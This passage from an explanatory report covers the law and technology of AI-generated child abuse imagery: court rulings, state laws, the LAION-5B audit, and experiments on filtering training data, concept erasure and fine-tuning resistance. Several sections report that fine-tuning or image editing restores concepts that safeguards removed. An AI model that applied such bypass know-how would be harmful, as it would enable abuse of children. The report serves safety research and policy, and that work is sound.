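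The strongest objection is that the facts have changed since 2002, when a court could assume that investigators could usually tell a virtual image from a photograph. The Seventh Circuit accepted that today's technology was probably unimaginable then and was concerned about where the older cases draw the line, but it said that only the Supreme Court could move that line. One judge wrote separately that courts would benefit from new guidance, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026). Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also calls on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

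The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it covers only possession at home of images that show no real child. Anderegg still faces the other charges, including the one for making the images. Oddly, he may have had a right to keep pictures that it was a crime to produce. The appeal concerned only the possession charge, so the court did not have to decide whether the right to keep such images implies a right to make them.

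Under this ruling, prosecutors who find realistic images at someone's home and nothing else may have to prove that the images show a real child, and AI-image detectors are too unreliable to determine whether they do.

British courts do not face this problem, because the constitutional rules behind the US ruling have no real counterpart in the United Kingdom (Gullon-Scott, 2026, *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*).

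### Three state laws on tools

No federal law specifically bans making or possessing a generator of CSAM, but some states have begun to do so. Mai and colleagues compare three of them:

| State | What the law bans | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM | The developer's intent |
| Tennessee | Knowingly possessing, distributing or producing tools designed to create CSAM | The tool's design |
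| Minnesota | Letting users nudify an identifiable person through a website, program or service one controls | What the service does |

The Texas law, which covers NCII as well as CSAM, is the hardest to apply because a developer with any genuine second purpose lacks the "sole" intent it requires. Tennessee's law resembles the British offence and would raise the same problems of proof. Unlike the Texas law, it covers people who only possess a tool.

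In Minnesota, an operator breaks the law if its service will undress a photograph of a real person, regardless of intent or the service's official purpose. The law exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user. This exception presumably protects ordinary photo-editing software, and it may also cover some open-weight models that take skill to set up. A developer who has published a model no longer controls the copies, so it is doubtful that the law would reach someone who only released the weights.

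A law based on function can easily cover too much. In July 2026 xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the Minnesota law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), a Techdirt writer who is highly critical of Grok, still considers the lawsuit a good one and the law "ridiculously overbroad". App stores would also have trouble identifying nudification apps, according to Mai and colleagues, because these use the same editing operations as many legitimate apps. A store could test an app by trying to undress someone in a photo, but this might produce an illegal image.

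### How police found the offenders

The Anderegg investigation began after Meta reported to the CyberTipline in October 2023 that an Instagram user had sent apparent AI CSAM to an account belonging to a minor. According to the court's summary of the allegations, the user had also told the minor how he made the images. Police linked the account to Anderegg, searched his home and examined his laptop.

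Detection may have played a part here, but how Meta noticed the message is unclear from the summary. A classifier could have flagged the images, the recipient could have complained, or Meta could have been looking for adults who contact children. In any case, Meta could report only what he sent through Instagram.

In October 2024, a British court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI to turn ordinary photographs of real children, some sent by customers, into abuse images. Police caught him because he offered his services to an undercover officer in a chatroom, so the case did not depend on a company detecting an image. Nelson used a commercial graphics program rather than an open-weight generator, but the same kind of police work would succeed against someone who sold images from a downloaded model.

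Several people have been arrested on suspicion of using Grok to produce CSAM, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC (Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, 2026). Because Grok is a hosted service, X could connect an image with an account, which no company can do when someone uses a downloaded model and shares nothing.

These cases can't show how often police find people who make images at home. Anderegg allegedly contacted a child and Nelson sold his images, so other people had a chance to notice what they were doing. Offenders who do neither are much less likely to appear in court, so known prosecutions probably overstate what police can do.

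Some offenders will be found because police search their devices for another reason. Under Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, border officers who reasonably suspect that a traveller is carrying CSAM can require the person to unlock a phone or laptop. A scan takes about 15 seconds to compare the device's files with the police database of known abuse images. In trials with travellers who consented, 70% of 44 devices yielded useful intelligence, and a third of that intelligence was relevant to child protection, according to the factsheet on the Act.

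The scan uses hash matching, so it cannot recognise newly generated images. It can still lead police to someone who makes them if the device also holds older material. A match gives police a reason for a full examination, in which they may find the generator, add-ons and prompts that a court would need as evidence of purpose.

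## Can a model be made unable to produce such images before release?

Before release, a developer still controls the model's training data and weights, and can try to make it unable to produce abuse images. Takedown and prosecution begin only after someone has a working model.

### Abuse images in a public dataset

LAION-5B is a list of the web addresses and captions of about 5.8 billion pictures. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, compiled it from a public crawl of the web, and developers used parts of it to train some of the most popular open-weight generators. The list doesn't include the pictures themselves, so anyone who trains a model on it has to download them from the original websites.

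*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search of the dataset for CSAM. Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explained the method in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). The search began with the entries that seemed most likely to lead to abuse images. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service fetched each picture and compared it with hashes of known CSAM, so the researchers did not have to download or view any of the pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to view such material, checked the matches.

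Thiel then looked for other entries that resembled the confirmed ones, which gave hundreds of thousands of new candidates to run through PhotoDNA. A classifier picked out possible abuse images that no hotline had listed yet. Finally, Thiel compared NCMEC's list of cryptographic hashes with the hashes stored in the dataset.

The search found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. It covered more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). That is about 0.6% of the dataset's 5.8 billion entries, but these were the most suspicious ones, so scaling up the result would greatly exaggerate the total.

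The count is still probably too low. About 30% of the addresses Thiel checked no longer worked, though they may have worked when developers downloaded their training pictures. If dead links were as likely as live ones to have led to CSAM, the true number would be about 43% higher. Thiel estimated that it was 30% to 50% higher, but had a "gut feeling" that the total could be two to five times what the search had found.

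### The cleaned version

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it compared the entries with 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian centre, and with others from Thiel. It could do this without opening any of the pictures because it had calculated their hashes in early 2023 for another purpose. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones.

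LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the links are probably dead, and says this figure refutes claims of many thousands. The figure may be an upper bound on working links to images that the hotlines had listed, but not on all the CSAM in the dataset, because LAION used cryptographic hashes, which find only exact copies of listed files.

According to LAION's figures, the two hotlines' lists produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089, nearly half, came only from Thiel's list of about 3,100 hashes. Some of these may be suspected images that nobody confirmed. But if most of them are CSAM, the hotlines' 16.2 million hashes alone would have missed almost half of the abuse images that LAION removed.

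If LAION had removed only the links to abuse images from its dataset, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of those links. LAION avoided this by removing many other entries at the same time. One new version leaves out 65 million entries (1.1% of the original), and a stricter one leaves out 176 million (3%), including most of the sexual content.

The clean-up did not change models already trained on the original dataset, and Thiel considers those models the main source of harm. Thiel also points out that outsiders could examine LAION-5B only because it was public. Most companies keep their training data private, and it may also contain CSAM, as the data Amazon scanned did.

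### Why removing CSAM is not enough

Even 2,236 links would be only about one in 2.6 million entries. According to the Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, the abuse images probably influenced the models, especially where the same picture of a victim appeared repeatedly. But the report does not claim that the images had a drastic effect beyond the models' ability to combine what they learned about children with what they learned about sexual activity.

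In their experiment with blonde hair and glasses, which used a public collection of celebrities' faces, Kale and colleagues found that models combined the two features only when there was enough training data. A developer who removed enough pictures of one concept might therefore prevent the combination. However, hair colour and glasses are simple features of a face, so the experiment cannot show how many pictures a developer would have to remove to prevent CSAM.

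A developer can try to remove either sexual content or children from the training data. Sexual content is hard to define, and Creţu and colleagues cite studies in which an earlier series of models still produced it even though the developer had left out the pictures rated most explicit. They also cite an experiment in which researchers removed all pictures of people and then could not get the model to depict anyone. That would prevent CSAM, at least until someone changed the model, but few people would want a general-purpose generator that cannot draw a person.

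Developers give up less if they remove only the pictures of children. Child-protection groups recommend keeping such pictures out of any training data that includes adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations. Creţu and colleagues' study was the first to test whether this filtering would prevent AI CSAM.

### What happens when a developer filters out children

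Creţu and colleagues trained generators from scratch on two datasets, one with 2.3 million pictures and one with 34.3 million. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on those left after an automatic filter removed any it judged to show a child. They kept the other training conditions as similar as possible, including the random starting values.

Researchers could not lawfully test whether the models could produce CSAM, so they tested whether the models could produce a child wearing glasses. Glasses, like nudity, change a person's appearance and can affect whether viewers think the person is a child. Human raters judged the images and estimated ages.

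| | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of children that the filter caught | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Pictures of children left (estimate) | about 9,800 | about 519,000 |
| Attempts needed with hand-written prompts | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed with automatically improved prompts | 9 | 7 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |
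| Average apparent age, filtered model after fine-tuning | 11.3 | 9.9 |

"Attempts needed" is the number of pictures someone would have to generate for a 95% chance that at least one showed a child wearing glasses. If a share *r* of pictures show this, the chance of getting at least one in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With *r* at 23%, eleven attempts give a 94.4% chance and twelve give 95.7%. A result of 12 therefore means that nearly one picture in four still showed a child wearing glasses, which the filter was meant to prevent.

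Filtering had an effect. The raters were much less confident that pictures from the filtered models showed a child wearing glasses, and the children they saw looked seven or eight years older. But a 15-year-old is still legally a child, and twelve attempts are little obstacle when each takes seconds.

Kale and colleagues cite this study as showing that models can still make the combination with 94% of child images removed, but the 94% figure applies only to the smaller dataset. In the larger one, the filter missed about one child image in eight, and children appeared in about 2% of the remaining images, compared with 0.6% in the smaller one. Creţu and colleagues suggest that more training data makes the forbidden combination easier to produce, but the weaker filtering could also explain why the model trained on the larger dataset needed fewer attempts.

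A better filter might do more, but Kale and colleagues list as an open question what removing, say, 99.9% of the unwanted pictures would do. If children appear in 7% of a dataset of 2 billion pictures, a filter that removed 99.9% of those pictures would still leave 140,000. That is 14 times as many as remained in the smaller dataset, but a far smaller share of the total. Nobody knows whether the number or the share matters more.

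### Fine-tuning after filtering

Anyone who has the weights can also teach the model what the filter removed. After Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models, the one trained on the smaller dataset needed only one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the one trained on the larger dataset needed no more. Fine-tuning also made the children look younger again, though they still looked two to four years older on average than those from the unfiltered models.

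The researchers then tested what would happen if a filter missed nothing. They chose a cartoon creature that was introduced after an existing open-weight model was trained, so the training data could not have included it. No prompt they tried produced the creature. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of it, 87 of 100 generated pictures showed the creature wearing glasses.

Filtering also made no significant difference when the researchers adapted models to depict a particular child, as offenders do with known victims. But the test was small and could have missed a moderate effect. It used three child actors, ten pictures of each from every model, and five raters from within the team.

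Creţu and colleagues propose a way to decide whether a defence is strong enough. Add the time needed to adapt the model to the time needed to make and check one picture, multiplied by the number of attempts:

*time to adapt* + *time per picture* × *attempts needed* ≥ *time the developer wants to impose*

A developer might aim to make getting sexual abuse imagery out of a model take a very long time, such as 20 years. A hosted service that does not offer fine-tuning can concentrate on increasing the number of attempts needed. For an open-weight model, adapting the model would have to take about as much effort as training a new one from scratch, but with existing methods it takes less than an hour.

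The study concludes that current methods of filtering out children give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. This is convincing for users willing to fine-tune, as many offenders on dark-web forums evidently are. The claim about open-weight models is too strong for people who only type prompts, because they face the same small obstacle whether the model is open or hosted. The study also removed only children, one of the two concepts behind CSAM. If a developer removed sexual content as well, someone would have to restore both, which might take more effort.

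Glasses may also be a poor substitute for sexual content. All the test pictures showed faces, and any bodies in them were clothed. Abuse imagery is more complex, so it might be harder for a filtered model to produce than a picture of a child wearing glasses. But the experiment with the cartoon creature shows that a model with no knowledge of a concept can still learn it later.

### What filtering costs ordinary users

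Because the filter also flagged many pictures without children, it removed about 27% of all the pictures in each dataset.

Filtering had little effect on overall image quality, but it changed pictures related to children. When Creţu and colleagues asked filtered models for a "mother", the women looked older than those from the unfiltered models. The model trained on the larger dataset also had more trouble with playgrounds, probably because that dataset contained only pictures with faces, and most people in playgrounds are children.

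A filter with fewer false alarms solved some of these problems, but with the smaller dataset it made playgrounds harder to generate and images of mothers less photographic. A larger dataset would probably contain enough pictures of playgrounds to make them easy to generate again. The way the model depicts mothers might still change, though, because filtering removes some kinds of pictures of mothers more often than others.

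Filtering also takes a lot of computing. The best methods would take 10 to 476 years to go through a dataset of about 2 billion pictures one at a time. A large company can divide the work among many machines. The researchers did this with eight specialised processors, which labelled the larger dataset in nine days. The expense is small for a company that can afford to train a leading generator, but serious for a university or a volunteer project.

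### Removing a concept from a finished model

A developer may discover CSAM in its training data only after training a model. The surest remedy is to delete the images and retrain the model, but this may cost too much. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change the finished weights so that the model no longer produces an unwanted concept, an approach called concept erasure or approximate unlearning.

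Some of these methods need only a written description of the concept, which is a great advantage in removing CSAM because the developer doesn't have to possess or generate illegal images. However, Kale and colleagues report that carefully chosen prompts can bring the concept back, and that the methods make removal likely but not certain. Mai and colleagues cite 2026 research in which models that seemed unable to produce nudity after erasure did so when used to edit pictures. Testing with text prompts alone can therefore overstate how well erasure has worked.

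Kale and colleagues want "exact unlearning", a guarantee that the deleted abuse images have no effect on anything the model produces. This would matter a great deal to the victims in those images. But to make the model safe, the developer would also have to remove its ability to combine children with sexual content.

Some researchers are trying to build models that let developers control such combinations. One proposal keeps sensitive material in a separate store that the model draws on, so that a developer could later remove it. Kale and colleagues note that this requires reliably sorting the sensitive pictures from the rest, and that it may reduce the quality of harmless ones. Other researchers try to find the parts of a model that represent each concept, which could let a developer weaken the connections between them. But this usually involves generating pictures of those concepts, which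 researchers may not lawfully do for CSAM.

### Weights that resist harmful fine-tuning

A user who can retrain an open-weight model could undo all of these changes. Kale and colleagues therefore call resistance to harmful fine-tuning "imperative". They want a model that people can still adapt to a drawing style or a product, but not to abuse imagery.

The main approach is to train the model so that harmful fine-tuning damages it. During training, the developer simulates an attempt to teach the model a forbidden task, measures how well the attempt works, and adjusts the weights to make such attempts less effective. The developer also trains the model to learn permitted tasks normally. Researchers first demonstrated such "self-destructing" models in 2023 with programs that classify data, and others explored similar methods for image generators in 2024 and 2025.

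These methods do not yet solve the problem for CSAM. According to Kale and colleagues' 2026 review, defences against LoRA training in particular are lacking, although offenders commonly use LoRAs. Many methods also require the developer to train on the task it wants to block, which for CSAM would mean using illegal material. A developer could block fine-tuning on children or on adult sexual content separately, but this would also stop lawful uses of each. Blocking only the combination would affect ordinary users much less, but researchers have hardly explored how to do it.

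Evidence from language models is more encouraging. Kale and colleagues cite studies in which filtering the training data reduced harmful abilities, including one from 2025 that presents filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard. The result may not apply to image generators, because a language model that lacks specialised scientific knowledge has many facts to learn, while an image generator that already draws people well may need to learn only how children look different from adults.

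### Testing without making the images

Developers cannot lawfully generate CSAM to check whether these defences work. Some therefore test with harmless stand-ins, and others avoid testing for CSAM altogether, according to Kale and colleagues.

Researchers typically use adult nudity or ordinary pictures of children as stand-ins for CSAM, and consenting adults for NCII victims. Mai and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to the real material. A defence could pass every lawful test and still fail against CSAM because the model represents abuse imagery differently from the stand-in, or because offenders adapt models in ways that researchers have not tried.

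Testing would have limits even if it were legal. Suppose a tester generates 1,000 pictures and none is abusive. By the usual 95% standard, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a user who generated another 1,000 pictures, which takes less than three hours at ten seconds each, would have a 95% chance of getting at least one abusive picture. The result also applies only to the kinds of prompts the tester tried. A few successful attempts are enough to show that a defence is too weak, but no practical amount of testing can prove that it would stop a patient offender.

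Kale and colleagues suggest testing a model by checking the generation process partway through, before the noise has become an image. This could reduce the legal risk and spare testers from seeing abuse imagery, but someone would still have to confirm that the check works on real examples.

### Britain's testing defence

Britain has begun to create a lawful way to test whether a model can produce CSAM. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), written while Parliament was considering the bill, says that existing law blocks companies from doing this testing or exposes them to significant legal risk, so they cannot tell when their safeguards fail.

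The bill originally let ministers authorise tests only to investigate generators of child abuse images. The government widened this power into what is now section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which covers AI and other technology and applies to non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography as well as child sexual abuse material. Testers could examine whether a system was made to produce such material and whether it can be used to do so. The second question is the important one for general-purpose generators, which the new offence on image generators does not cover.

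Testing under section 111 can start only after ministers have made regulations, both Houses of Parliament have approved them, and ministers have authorised the tester. According to the memorandum, the regulations may set conditions and fees for authorisation and make it an offence to break the conditions. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. This would be a significant change for the IWF, which is not currently allowed to generate such material.

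The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but as of November the defence was not yet in operation, according to Mai and colleagues. Even when it is, testing will be voluntary unless Parliament requires it, and careless developers are the least likely to volunteer. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the reform but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

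Authorised testers would also need to examine fine-tuned versions of a model, because a filtered model might refuse every request as released and still produce abuse images after an hour of fine-tuning. The memorandum covers whether a technology "may be used" to create prohibited material, which seems broad enough to let testers adapt a model first. If the adapted model fails, the developer can still keep the weights on its own servers.

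The United States has no comparable exemption at either the federal or state level. Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to let vetted institutions run secure, limited tests.

Until that happens, American developers will have to rely on stand-ins, and the British scheme could help them choose better ones. Mai and colleagues propose that authorised organisations repeat stand-in experiments with real material. If a model's ability to produce a particular harmless combination reliably predicted its ability to produce CSAM, developers anywhere could legally test for that combination instead.
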